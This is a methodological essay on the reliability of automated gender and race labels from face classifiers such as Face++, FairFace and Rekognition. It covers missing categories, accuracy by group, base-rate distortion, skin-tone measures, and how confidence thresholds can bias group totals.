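Photograph collections from the web now include AI-generated faces. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) made 26,400 such faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each prompt asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white man or woman, usually with an adjective such as "happy" or "unhappy", "attractive" or "unattractive". The team cropped the pictures to the face and ran the open classifiers InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace on them.

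The classifiers mislabelled women substantially more often than men, especially women in images the team had generated from prompts with negative adjectives. Many of the prompts differed by only one word, so the result suggests that the classifiers partly associate being a woman with looking cheerful or attractive.

But the team counted a label as correct when it matched the gender in the prompt, and the generator may not always have followed the prompt. If it drew an "untrustworthy woman" with a heavy jaw and stubble, "male" would be a reasonable label. Asking people to judge the gender of the same faces would show how many of the errors came from the generator.

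News photographs often show female politicians arguing or frowning, while advertisements mostly show women smiling. If a classifier is more likely to label a woman as a man when she isn't smiling, it will undercount women more in news photographs than in advertisements. A researcher who compares the two should check the labels in both by hand.

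## What the race categories leave out

A race classifier can mislabel a face because the right label isn't on its list. Face++ sorted every face into White, Black or Asian, so it gave one of those three labels to Mexicans, Iranians and people with one Black and one white parent.

A researcher cannot tell from the confidence score whether a better category is missing from the list. A classifier usually divides a total of 1 among its categories, so the score measures how well a face fits one category compared with the others. Suppose a Mexican woman's face scores 0.88 for White, 0.09 for Asian and 0.03 for Black. If the list had only Asian and Black, the same calculation would give 0.75 for Asian. The researcher could not tell from either score whether "Latina" would have fitted better.

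For some people, the forced label is correct but incomplete. The 2010 US census asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a Cuban American could be both white and Hispanic. Chakraborty and colleagues drew the same distinction, noting as a limitation that Face++ returned a race but no ethnicity. Version 3 of the Face++ interface then called the field "ethnicity", although its values were still races. Someone who finds "ethnicity: White" in an old dataset could wrongly conclude that the service had classified the person as non-Hispanic.

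### The lists compared

Services and open models use different race categories. Baidu, a Chinese company whose documentation still described a race field in December 2025, uses "yellow, white, black, and arabs". Its sample reply gives one face a score of 0.9996 for "yellow", a term that many English speakers find offensive. FairFace offers a short list of race categories and a full one.

| Service or model | Categories | Some groups without their own category |
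|---|---|---|
| Face++, when it returned race | White, Black, Asian | Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian |
| Baidu | Yellow, White, Black, Arab | Latino, South Asian |
| SkyBiometry | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Hispanic | Middle Eastern |
| FairFace, short list | White, Black, Asian, Indian | Latino, Middle Eastern |
| FairFace, full list | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Native American, Pacific Islander |

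None of these lists has a label for mixed-race people. Khan and Fu (2021) point out in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that adding categories can't fully solve this problem, because any system that gives each face a single category will fail to describe people who belong to several.

The same category name can also cover different people. "Asian" in the US census includes Indians, while FairFace's short list puts Indians in a separate category. A researcher who compares FairFace's Asian count with the census figure is therefore comparing different groups.

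### How FairFace got its seven categories

Kärkkäinen and Joo began with the census groups: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They kept Latino as a race "which can be judged from the facial appearance", according to the first version of *FairFace*. They then separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people because they thought these groups looked clearly distinct. They dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few examples.

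Most of the 108,501 faces come from Flickr. The researchers first labelled 7,125 randomly drawn faces to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs. They then adjusted how many pictures they took from each country, and stopped sampling the United States and Europe once they had enough white faces. Many of the non-white faces therefore probably show people living elsewhere, which matters to anyone who runs the classifier on American or European photographs.

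As with gender, at least two of three paid workers had to agree on each race label. If all three disagreed, three new workers labeled the picture, and if they also all disagreed, the researchers discarded it. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the faces that people find hardest to place, which a classifier trained on the remaining pictures still has to label in a real collection.

The labels record perceived race, although later papers sometimes misreport this. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) describes FairFace's seven categories as "self-identified". Readers who believed that would think the classifier's accuracy measures how well it predicts people's own racial identity, but nobody asked the people in the Flickr photographs how they identify.

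### Accuracy for each group

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their open classifier on the tweets, news pictures and protest photographs described earlier. The table shows the share of each group that the classifier labelled correctly in 2019.

| Group | Twitter | News | Protests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Black | 70% | 89% | 86% | 82% |
| East Asian | 71% | 89% | 70% | 76% |
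| Middle Eastern | 74% | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Indian | 49% | 69% | 65% | 61% |
| Southeast Asian | 47% | 15% | 51% | 38% |
| Latino | 31% | 27% | 17% | 25% |
| All non-white | 55% | 69% | 68% | 64% |

The classifier did little better than random guessing (14%) on Latino faces, and no better on Southeast Asian faces in the news. Overall accuracy was 82%, which hides most of these errors because roughly three in five of the faces were white.

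More training data doesn't seem to improve accuracy on Latino faces. Kärkkäinen and Joo also trained the classifier on smaller sets of 9,000 and 18,000 faces. Between the smallest set and the full one, accuracy on Middle Eastern faces rose from 54% to 74%, while accuracy on Latino faces fell from 28% to 25%. This counts against their claim that people can judge from a face whether someone is Latino. If the workers who labeled the photos mostly relied on something else, such as the setting, the classifier would have had little to learn from the faces.

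Newer work can have the same weakness despite high average accuracy. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found that FairFace gave the right race for 90% of the Chicago Face Database portraits, but did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the others. The researchers therefore merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern into "Others". The merged counts are more reliable, but they can't be used to study Latino people separately.

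### Results from 2026

Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested open vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on about 2,000 FairFace images balanced by race and gender. Each model chose from FairFace's seven race categories in a multiple-choice question. The best model, InternVL2.5, got 69% right. It correctly classified 92% of East Asian, 90% of Black, 80% of white and 70% of Indian faces, but only 58% of Middle Eastern, 54% of Latino and 42% of Southeast Asian faces.

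These are small models from around the start of 2025, and the much stronger commercial models of 2026 may do better. The two groups with the worst results are still the same as in 2019.

The 69% also depends on what surrounds the face. When the researchers cropped the pictures tightly, InternVL2.5's accuracy on Southeast Asian faces fell from 42% to 19%. The wider pictures show clothes and surroundings, so some correct answers may reflect where someone was photographed. A Thai family could get one label in holiday photos from Norway and another in photos taken at home.

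When a model mislabels a face, it inflates the count of another group, which matters as much as undercounting the correct one. The table shows the two labels that three of the models most often gave to tightly cropped faces from each group.

| Model | Latino faces | Middle Eastern faces | Southeast Asian faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | White 37%, Latino 24% | White 45%, Middle Eastern 22% | East Asian 73%, Middle Eastern 14% |
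| LaViDa-Dream | East Asian 63%, Black 19% | East Asian 44%, White 26% | East Asian 84%, Middle Eastern 6% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Indian 37%, White 24% | White 35%, Indian 25% | East Asian 42%, Indian 32% |

In a collection where one person in five is Latino, LLaVA-1.5 would add about 7 percentage points to the white share, and LaViDa-Dream would add about 13 points to the East Asian share. The two LaViDa models share a training procedure and image-processing component but use different language models. The choice of language model, which few social scientists would consider carefully, can therefore determine which group appears to grow.

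All these models had a "Latino" option. A classifier without one must assign every Latino face to another group, and the researcher cannot tell what share went to each group without checking a sample.

### How far people agree

Some of these errors may be on pictures that people also disagree about. The three volunteers who labelled Twitter pictures for Chakraborty and colleagues agreed closely about race (a kappa of 0.865), but they had very few categories to choose from, and agreement drops when the list is longer.

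Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, trained a classifier to label nearly 200 million people in a collection of captioned web images. The classifier uses seven race categories similar to FairFace's, plus "unclear" for pictures without enough visual evidence. Two people independently labelled 648 of the images. Kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between each person and the classifier.

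If the labels were spread evenly, a kappa of 0.654 would mean that two people choose the same label for about 70% of the images. That is close to InternVL2.5's 69%, although the pictures differ. A classifier is unlikely to match one person's labels much more often than a second person does. The people and the classifier also confused the same groups, mainly White with Latino and Middle Eastern, and East Asian with Southeast Asian.

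*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* found the same pattern with 19 raters. They identified white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The team concluded that these groups are hard to tell apart by sight alone, for people and models alike. That probably explains a large share of the errors, but it can't explain why LaViDa-Dream labelled a third of white faces East Asian, a mistake few people would make.

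### How far datasets agree

Khan and Fu asked whether the same category name means the same thing in different datasets. They took four face datasets labeled White, Black, Asian and Indian (after merging FairFace's two Asian groups), trained the same classifier on each, and tested each trained classifier on the other three.

Every classifier was less accurate on the other datasets than on its own. The one trained on a dataset called BFW fell the most, from 90% on BFW faces to an average of 72% on the others. BFW contains only 800 people, so its classifier might have seen too little variety. To test that explanation, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. In three of the four datasets, the three classifiers agreed with one another more than the four full classifiers did, although each had learned from only a third of the dataset's faces. The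 rules for who belongs in which category therefore seem to differ between datasets.

The full classifiers agreed most about Black faces, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian (0.73), Indian (0.65) and white faces (0.62). Khan and Fu suspected that the high agreement on Black faces came from a narrow idea of what a Black person looks like. They collected photographs of eight ethnic groups by hand to find out:

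- **High agreement:** Korean (0.96), Icelandic (0.94), Gambian (0.89)
- **Moderate agreement:** Bengali (0.70), Ethiopian (0.58)
- **Low agreement:** Sardinian (0.49), Filipino (0.47), Balochi, from western South Asia (0.35)

With only 27 to 49 faces per group, the difference between Sardinians and Filipinos is not meaningful, but the gap between Koreans and Filipinos is large. The classifiers recognised people who looked like typical examples of a category but disagreed about many others who would belong to it by geography. A study of Ethiopian newspapers could therefore get quite different results from two classifiers that agree almost perfectly about Gambians.

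More photographs of the same person won't necessarily make the classifiers agree. In the two datasets with several pictures of each person, the classifiers kept disagreeing about the same individuals, so their errors did not cancel out as random errors would.

### When a category is rare

Even a good classifier can badly overestimate the size of a small group. Suppose 5% of the people in a collection are Asian, and a service correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 8% of everyone else Asian. Out of 1,000 people, it gives the label to 45 of the 50 Asian people and to 76 of the other 950. The estimated share is 12.1% instead of 5%, and nearly two thirds of the people labeled Asian are not Asian.

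The formula given earlier for the share of women applies here too. If half the people were Asian, the same service would report 49%, which is almost right. When a category is rare, the remaining people are so numerous that even a small error rate among them can wrongly add more people to the category than truly belong to it. Estimates of change over time are also distorted. If the true share doubled from 5% to 10%, the reported share would rise only from 12.1% to 16.2%, an increase of about a third.

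This is the difficulty with the racial shares that Chakraborty and colleagues reported for Twitter users in the United States in 2016.

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users, as labelled by Face++ | 67.9% | 13.7% | 18.3% |
| US population | 72.4% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

They concluded that Asian people were about four times as common on Twitter as in the population. But they published only an overall accuracy for race, 79%, and no confusion matrix. If Face++ recognised 90% of Asian users, the true Asian share depends on how often it labelled other users Asian. If it never did, the true share was 20%. If it mislabelled 8% of them, as in the invented example, the true share was 13%. If it mislabelled 15%, the true share was about 4%, slightly below the population figure. All three are compatible with an accuracy of 79%, so we can't tell from the published figures whether Asian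 people were over-represented.

The comparison with the census has another flaw. The three population figures add up to 89.8%, because about one American in ten reported another race or more than one. Face++ had no such option, so its shares add up to about 100%. If it labelled half of those people Asian, that alone would raise its Asian share by about five points.

Women made up 61% of the users labelled Asian, compared with 52% of those labelled white or Black. This may be a real feature of Twitter, or Face++ may have been more likely to label young women's pictures Asian. Some users may also have shown someone else's face. Two of the study's examples of topics promoted mostly by "Asian" users concern Korean pop groups, whose fans often use a singer's photograph as their profile picture. Nobody has tested these explanations on these data.

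The study's main results are more reliable than this comparison because they compare the people who promoted each topic with all Twitter users, and Face++ labelled both groups. If its error rates were the same for both, the errors would shrink the differences between them without reversing their direction. Either way, the results don't identify Latino users, so a topic promoted mainly by Latino users might appear to be promoted mainly by white users.

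### Skin tone instead of race

Some researchers avoid racial categories by measuring skin tone, which has the advantage of being visible. The Fitzpatrick types used in *Gender Shades* describe how skin reacts to the sun. The newer Monk scale, developed by Ellis Monk, has ten tones, which annotators match to a face using colour samples.

Software can also compute a number directly from the pixels. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines the lightness of the skin, L\*, with its position between blue and yellow, b\*:

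ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180 / π

A higher individual typology angle means lighter skin. For a face with L\* = 70 and b\* = 15, the angle is 53 degrees. If the same person stands in a dim room and L\* falls to 55, the angle is 18 degrees. On the usual cut-offs, this person moves from "light" to "tan" although their skin has not changed. Official portraits partly avoid this problem because photographers control the lighting, but selfies and news pictures do not.

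Human annotators can try to allow for lighting, with mixed success. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators followed a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting. They chose the same Monk tone for 38.8% of the images in a validation set and came within one tone of each other for 88%. Annotators can therefore use the scale to separate light skin from dark, but it works much less well for separating neighbouring tones. When Lafargue and colleagues had three non-experts assign Fitzpatrick types, the annotators so rarely agreed on types III and IV that the team merged the two types.

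Training annotators might help. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) introduces photographs of 19 people across the whole Monk scale, each in several poses and kinds of light, with a reference tone that Monk approved. A research team can use them to check whether its annotators give the same person the same tone in bright and poor light. Annotators should probably see whole faces, since *Skin Deep* (2023) found that they agreed more on faces than on patches of skin. But faces also show features that people associate with race, and these may influence the tone annotators choose.

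Even if it were measured better, skin tone would not reliably identify race. Kärkkäinen and Joo computed the ITA of faces from all seven of their groups and found that it couldn't separate some of them, such as East Asian and white people. It would do no better at identifying Latino people, whose skin ranges from very light to very dark. Skin tone alone doesn't predict a service's errors either. In the 2021 version of *FairFace*, Amazon and Microsoft labelled gender slightly more accurately for Indian faces than for white ones, although the Indian faces were darker.

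Questions about skin tone, such as whether a magazine prefers lighter-skinned Black models, require a measure of skin tone and may also require race labels. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) takes race from FairFace, then uses software to mask out everything but the face and measures skin tone from the remaining pixels. It counts a person as Black if FairFace gives that label using either its short or its full list of race categories. This rule misses fewer Black people than either list alone, but it also includes both lists' false positives, which would matter most in a group with few Black members.

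## Discarding low-confidence labels

Discarding labels below a confidence threshold usually makes the remaining labels more accurate on average. But it can make the totals for each group less accurate, because the people whose labels are discarded may differ from the rest.

The method needs a score for each label, which Rekognition still returns for gender but Face++ had dropped by 2019.

### Accuracy against coverage

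Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, plot the accuracy of the labels that remain against the coverage. The plot shows what each threshold costs, and a researcher can draw one in four steps:

1. Take a few hundred detected faces at random and find a reference label for each.
2. Sort the faces by confidence score, highest first.
3. Go down the list and note, after each face, what share of the sample the list has covered so far and what share of those labels are right.
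4. Plot coverage on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

The table does this in bands for an invented sample of 400 faces. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at the bottom of each band.

| Gender score | Faces | Right | Coverage | Accuracy of labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 100 | 240 | 235 (98%) | 60% | 97.9% |
| 95 to 99 | 60 | 54 (90%) | 75% | 96.3% |
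| 90 to 95 | 30 | 25 (83%) | 82.5% | 95.2% |
| 80 to 90 | 30 | 22 (73%) | 90% | 93.3% |
| 50 to 80 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 100% | 90.0% |

A confidence threshold of 80 removes 40 labels, of which 16 are wrong. Raising the threshold from 95 to 99 removes another 60, of which 6 are wrong, so the researcher loses nine correct labels for each wrong one removed.

Each of the middle bands contains 30 faces, and another sample might well have 21 or 28 correct labels where this one has 25. In small samples, the curve is also noisy at high thresholds because few faces remain. Separate curves for women and men are still useful, even from a small sample, because the combined curve can't show whether the threshold discards one group more than the other.

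### What the scores mean

The hypothetical service is overconfident, because its labels with scores between 95 and 99 are right only 90% of the time. A cruder check of calibration doesn't require dividing the scores into bands. If the scores are calibrated, their average over a collection should equal the accuracy on that collection.

Face++'s confidence scores seem to have been too high in 2016. Chakraborty and colleagues found average scores of 95 for gender and 86 for race, but accuracy on the 100 pictures they checked was seven points lower for each, at 88% and 79%.

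The average confidence scores and the accuracies come from different sets of pictures, and the accuracies were measured on only 100. But the team drew those 100 at random from the same collection, so any difference between the two sets should be mainly due to chance. If Face++ had been right about gender 95% of the time, the chance of 12 or more errors in a sample of 100 would be less than one in 200. For race, the corresponding chance is about one in 30, and some of the mismatches may be pictures on which the volunteers also disagreed. The evidence for overconfidence is therefore fairly good for gender and weaker for race. The team did not publish the average score for the 100 pictures, which would have allowed a much cleaner comparison.

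Other researchers took the average score as a sign of quality. Messias and colleagues reported averages of 95.22% and 85.97% when they discussed the accuracy of Face++, with margins of a few hundredths of a point. Those margins show how precisely they knew the average score, not how many labels were right. They also cited Chakraborty and colleagues' check of Face++, but quoted only the kappa values of 1.0 for gender and 0.865 for race, which measure agreement among the volunteers. A reader could easily conclude that Face++ made no mistakes on gender, when it made 12 in 100.

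A commercial service can be useful even if its confidence scores aren't calibrated. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, its reply to the 2019 audit of Rekognition's gender labels, AWS explains that customers can trust a result more when its confidence score is higher. This is true as long as the scores rank the labels in the right order. If Amazon replaced every 80 with a 90 and every 90 with a 95, the ranking would stay the same, but a researcher's threshold of 90 would let through far more errors.

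Some evidence suggests that Face++'s confidence scores at least ranked labels sensibly. *Can social media assess demographic variations in physical activity attitudes?* (Polimis, 2017) cites a 2016 comparison by Rhue and Clark, who found that human annotators disagreed more often with Face++'s low-confidence labels. The scores look less sensible as probabilities. When Polimis sent Face++ a 1918 photograph of W. E. B. Du Bois, it returned "male" with 100% confidence. The label was right, but a probability of 100% would mean that Face++ never made a mistake on such a face.

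Scores that are calibrated on one collection can also be miscalibrated on another. Suppose a "Female" label with a score of 90 is right nine times out of ten in a collection with equal numbers of women and men. In a collection of company directors where only one in ten is a woman, the same label and score would be right only half the time if the photographs are otherwise similar, because there are far fewer women to label correctly and far more men to mislabel. Accuracy at a given score can also differ for particular groups. Rondina and colleagues found that about 5% of the labels for males with Down syndrome were wrong even at scores of 99 or more.

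### Thresholds in published studies

Few of the studies that used Face++ on Twitter pictures report a confidence threshold. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Messias and colleagues list one among their filters.

Reis, Kwak and colleagues (2017), in *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere*, apparently used a confidence threshold but did not give its value. They labelled Twitter users with Face++ to find out who shares news, and reported discarding about 70% of users because Face++ found no recognisable face or had low confidence. They did not report how many users they lost for each reason, and their method section mentions only missing faces and pictures with several faces. The split can't be worked out from the user counts either, which fall from 11,770,273 to 937,308, a loss of 92% rather than 70%. The starting count is probably an error, because it would mean that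 almost nobody shared more than one link in three months.

If Reis and colleagues used a threshold, it probably removed very few labels, since discarding many low scores would have raised the averages. Users in their final dataset had average confidence scores of 95.24% for gender and 86.12% for race, almost the same as in the two studies without a threshold, which drew on Twitter data from the same three months.

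Reis and colleagues argued that the remaining users were still representative and that all their reported results were statistically significant. Statistical significance can't show that the remaining users were representative, because the test compared people who shared news with other Twitter users after both groups had passed through the same filter. The test can show that the filtered groups differ, but it gives no information about the people the filter removed.

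Polimis handled low-confidence labels better in a study of how positively people write about exercise on Twitter, keeping only users whose race score was above 50%. This dropped 3,533 observations, a small number compared with the 147,178 tweets in the final sample. With three race categories, the highest score can be as low as 34, so a threshold of 50 removes the faces for which no category had a majority. The same threshold removes nothing for gender, because the higher of two scores is always at least 50.

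Polimis then repeated the analysis at higher thresholds for race. The table shows the average score for four of the six groups.

| Minimum race score | Black men | White women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 95 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 99 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

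The main result, that white women were the most positive group, holds only at 50. From 80 to 95 Black men come out ahead, and at 99 the two groups tie. At 99, Asian women also become the least positive group by some distance. (The paper's tables disagree about whether 3,516 or 5,416 of the users were Black, with the other number for Asian users, so the group names need some caution.)

Polimis concluded that thresholds can improve the accuracy of claims. The table doesn't support that, because without knowing the users' actual race, nobody can tell which row is closest to the truth. It does show that the results depend on the threshold. Any study that uses a threshold should include a table like this, with one row for no threshold, and should choose its main threshold before seeing the results.

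### Amazon's advice

ITIF's *Note to Press* (2019) reports that Amazon's documentation in January 2019 recommended a threshold of 99% or more for labels such as gender wherever a wrong label could harm the people pictured. Amazon's better-known 99% recommendation is for face recognition. In its reply to the audit, AWS told police forces to use only matches with a confidence of at least 99%, and elsewhere it warns that even 99% similarity doesn't guarantee that two faces match. A researcher who cites Amazon to justify a threshold should check which score the advice applies to.

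AWS now states that its gender labels are best suited to aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users on a social media platform, and advises against using them for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services. It gives no threshold for aggregate statistics. The advice to use a 99% threshold was meant to protect individuals from wrong labels and is a poor guide to getting an accurate total. In the invented sample above, that threshold would discard 40% of the faces.

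ITIF also complained that the audit published in January 2019, which covered Amazon and Kairos, had ignored confidence scores. It pointed to IBM's own repeat of the first audit, which found an error rate of 3.46% where the auditors had reported 16.97%. ITIF's complaint is reasonable, since a company that returns a score expects customers to use it. But IBM's figure covers only labels scored 99% or higher, and neither that figure nor ITIF's note shows how many darker-skinned women were left without a label. A service that leaves a third of them unlabeled could have a very low error rate and still be useless for counting them.

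In its reply to the audit, Amazon described its own test of gender labels on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. It reported no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It gave neither the accuracy nor the confidence threshold, although it had just criticised the auditors for not sharing theirs.

### Keeping only the faces on which two services agree

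When a service returns no score, a researcher can run a second service and discard the faces on which the two disagree. Zhong, Chang and colleagues did this with Face++ and Microsoft in *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017). They studied how people present themselves on different social networks, starting from About.me, a site where users list their other profiles. The two services agreed on gender for more than 88.5% of pictures with a single face.

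Zhong and colleagues kept only the labels that agreed and tested the method on 5,627 Flickr users whose gender they knew. The labels were right for over 98% of the men and over 96% of the women. Face++ alone was less accurate in most tests on ordinary profile pictures, although the different set of pictures may explain part of the gap.

The filter only catches errors that the services don't share. If both label a woman's face male, the error survives and looks more trustworthy than before. In 2018, Face++ labelled 92% of its IMDb-Wiki faces correctly and Microsoft 97%. If two such services made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 89% of faces, much as Zhong and colleagues found, and about 0.3% of the agreed labels would be wrong. The error rate on Flickr is much higher, at 2% to 4%. Some of those errors probably come from pictures of someone other than the account holder,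 but services trained on similar photographs are also likely to fail on the same faces.

Accuracy is still lower for women after filtering, and it is hard to tell how filtering affects the totals. Zhong and colleagues ended up with 63,012 men and 41,197 women, or 40% women, and noted that web traffic statistics also showed more men on About.me. But if the services disagreed more often about women's faces, the filter reduced the share of women. This can't be checked from the labels of the discarded faces, because each has one "Male" label and one "Female" label. The counts also add up to 104,209 "users", but only 101,065 people in the study had any profile picture, so these may be counts of pictures, not users.

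Requiring two services to agree, unlike setting a confidence threshold, gives researchers no way to adjust coverage. When Zhong and colleagues applied this filter to three age groups, on which the services disagreed more, only 62,076 users remained. Researchers who want to use the method for gender now need a replacement for Microsoft's service, such as an open model.

### A threshold that makes the total worse

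In a hypothetical collection of photos of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, a service labels 97% of the men and 90% of the women correctly. The researcher then applies a confidence threshold that keeps 4,800 men, 99% of them correctly labeled, and 4,000 women, 97% of them correctly labeled.

| | All labels | Labels above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| Women | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Men labelled correctly | 4,850 (97%) | 4,752 (99%) |
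| Women labelled correctly | 4,500 (90%) | 3,880 (97%) |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 98.1% |
| Share labelled "Female" | 46.5% | 44.6% |

The threshold removes 482 of the 650 wrong labels and raises accuracy by almost five percentage points. But it also lowers the estimated share of women from 46.5% to 44.6%, further from the true share of 50%.

Without a threshold, the whole shortfall in women's estimated share comes from wrong labels, because the service labels 500 women as male and only 150 men as female. With the threshold, few wrong labels remain, but the researcher has discarded 1,000 women and only 200 men. Women make up 4,000 of the 8,800 remaining faces, so their estimated share would be 45.5% even if every label were correct. The few wrong labels lower the estimate by nearly one more percentage point.

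In general, let p be the true share of women, let k and j be the shares of women and men whose labels survive the threshold, and let w and m be the shares of those surviving women and men with the wrong label. Then

share labelled "Female" = (p × k × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × j × m) / (p × k + (1 − p) × j)

Here k is 0.8 and j is 0.96. If the threshold had kept 88% of both groups, with the same accuracy among the kept labels, the result would have been 49.0%. A threshold improves a total when it removes wrong labels without removing more of one group than the other. It makes the total worse when the service gives women's faces lower confidence scores in general, including the faces it labels correctly. In this example, 620 of the 1,000 discarded women had the right label.

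The researcher can see how the threshold changed the reported share of women without any reference labels. Of the 1,200 discarded labels, 722 (60%) were "Female", compared with 44.6% of those kept, so the threshold lowered the reported share. Only a hand-checked sample can show whether this brought it closer to the true share or further from it.

### Why thresholds favour some groups

Jones and colleagues found that thresholds often help least where the classifier is already worst. They tested five datasets: photographs of celebrities and of birds, chest X-rays, online comments, and pairs of sentences. On average, accuracy rose as coverage fell in all five. For the group with the lowest accuracy in each dataset, the picture was much less encouraging:

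- In the sentence pairs, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.
- In the bird, X-ray and comment datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
- In the celebrity photographs, it fell steadily. The more confident the classifier was about people in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

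The celebrity dataset is the closest to face analysis, although the classifier predicted hair colour, not gender. The researchers chose datasets on which earlier classifiers were known to rely on misleading clues, so the results show what can happen but not how often.

A label's margin is its confidence if the label is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here starts at zero for a coin toss, so doubtful labels have margins near zero, confident correct labels have large positive margins, and confident mistakes have large negative ones. Discarding labels below a confidence threshold removes those with margins near zero, both positive and negative. Accuracy is then the number of remaining labels with positive margins divided by the total number remaining.

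If a group's margins are distributed symmetrically around a peak above zero, the classifier is right more than half the time, and discarding labels with margins near zero raises accuracy because it removes proportionally more of the wrong labels. If the peak is below zero, the classifier is wrong more than half the time, and discarding those labels lowers accuracy, leaving mostly confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues proved that whether accuracy rises or falls depends on whether it starts above or below 50%, for symmetric distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, as the normal distribution does.

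Accuracy for most gender labels is above that line. Even the 35% error rate for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* leaves an accuracy of 65%, so a threshold should help, though less than it helps lighter-skinned men. Accuracy for race labels may be below the line, since FairFace's classifier gave the right label to 25% of Latino faces. On this theory, a higher threshold would lower that percentage, because the remaining Latino faces would mainly be those the classifier confidently places in another group.

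Jones and colleagues also compared real thresholds with a benchmark that ignores groups. The benchmark keeps the same numbers of right and wrong labels as the real threshold but picks them at random. With the invented 10,000 faces, it would keep about 4,284 women and 4,516 men and give an estimate of 47.7% women, which is better than the estimate with the real threshold or with no threshold. In all five datasets, the real thresholds did substantially worse on the worst group than the benchmark did.

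They proved that a threshold can match the benchmark for the worst group only under a demanding condition. For women and men, with women the less accurate group, it is

borderline women / borderline men ≥ error rate for women / error rate for men

where "borderline" means the density of faces near zero confidence within each group. In the invented collection the error rates are 10% and 3%, so the service must find women's faces borderline at least 3.3 times as often as men's. That is an awkward result for anyone who wants to count people. The condition that lets women's accuracy catch up also makes a low threshold discard women more than three times as fast as men. The invented threshold does narrow the accuracy gap between men and women, from seven points to two, and it does so by throwing out five times as many women.

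A classifier that is equally accurate for every group largely avoids the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to be as accurate as possible on their worst-performing group, discarding low-confidence labels improved accuracy at a similar rate for every group. Teams that train their own model can do this if they have group labels for the training data, but Amazon's customers cannot.

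### Comparing groups after a threshold

Many studies use the labels to compare groups, for example to see whether men have more followers than women. Research on lending has examined how thresholds affect such comparisons. Some US lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their race, so regulators have inferred it from surnames and addresses. One such analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, but critics pointed to evidence that the method exaggerated the differences between races. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this could happen.

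In the paper's simplest example, 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group live in two neighbourhoods. The rich neighbourhood has 70 advantaged and 30 disadvantaged applicants, and the poor one has the reverse. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. A classifier that infers group from neighbourhood labels all the rich neighbourhood's applicants "advantaged" and all the poor one's "disadvantaged". The approval rates for those labels are 100% and 0%, so the gap appears to be 100 points.

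The neighbourhood is the evidence for the label, but it also affects the outcome. The same could be true of faces. Suppose a service is surest that a face is a woman's when she wears make-up and sits for a studio portrait, and users with such portraits also have more followers. Then the women above the threshold would have more followers than women in general. Messias and colleagues found that men were 47% of their users but 57% of the most-followed 1%. They had the confidence scores to repeat this comparison at several thresholds, and the results would have been worth including in the paper.

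Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a confidence threshold on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They inferred each applicant's race from the racial make-up of their census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and compared the results with the race the applicants had stated. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The estimated approval rates were close to the true rates for white applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, so the estimated gap between the groups was too large, especially at higher thresholds.

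The main reason is that the method labelled Black applicants "Black" only in mostly Black tracts, where they had lower approval rates than Black applicants elsewhere. The people it labelled most confidently were therefore not typical of their group. Similarly, the faces on which Khan and Fu's race classifiers agreed were stereotypical examples of a category.

A lower threshold gave a smaller error in the mortgage data, but Chen and colleagues advise against treating this as a general rule. Two biases happened to offset each other in that data, and they might not in other data.

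### When a threshold is worth using

A threshold makes sense when individual labels matter more than the total. In the invented collection, it cuts the share of wrong labels from 6.5% to 1.9%. A journalist who wants to interview 50 women found through their profile pictures, or a team choosing photographs for an experiment, loses nothing by ignoring faces with low-confidence labels. A threshold also removes absurd cases, such as a statue or a half-hidden face that the service labels on almost no evidence. Even a few such mistakes can embarrass the researchers.

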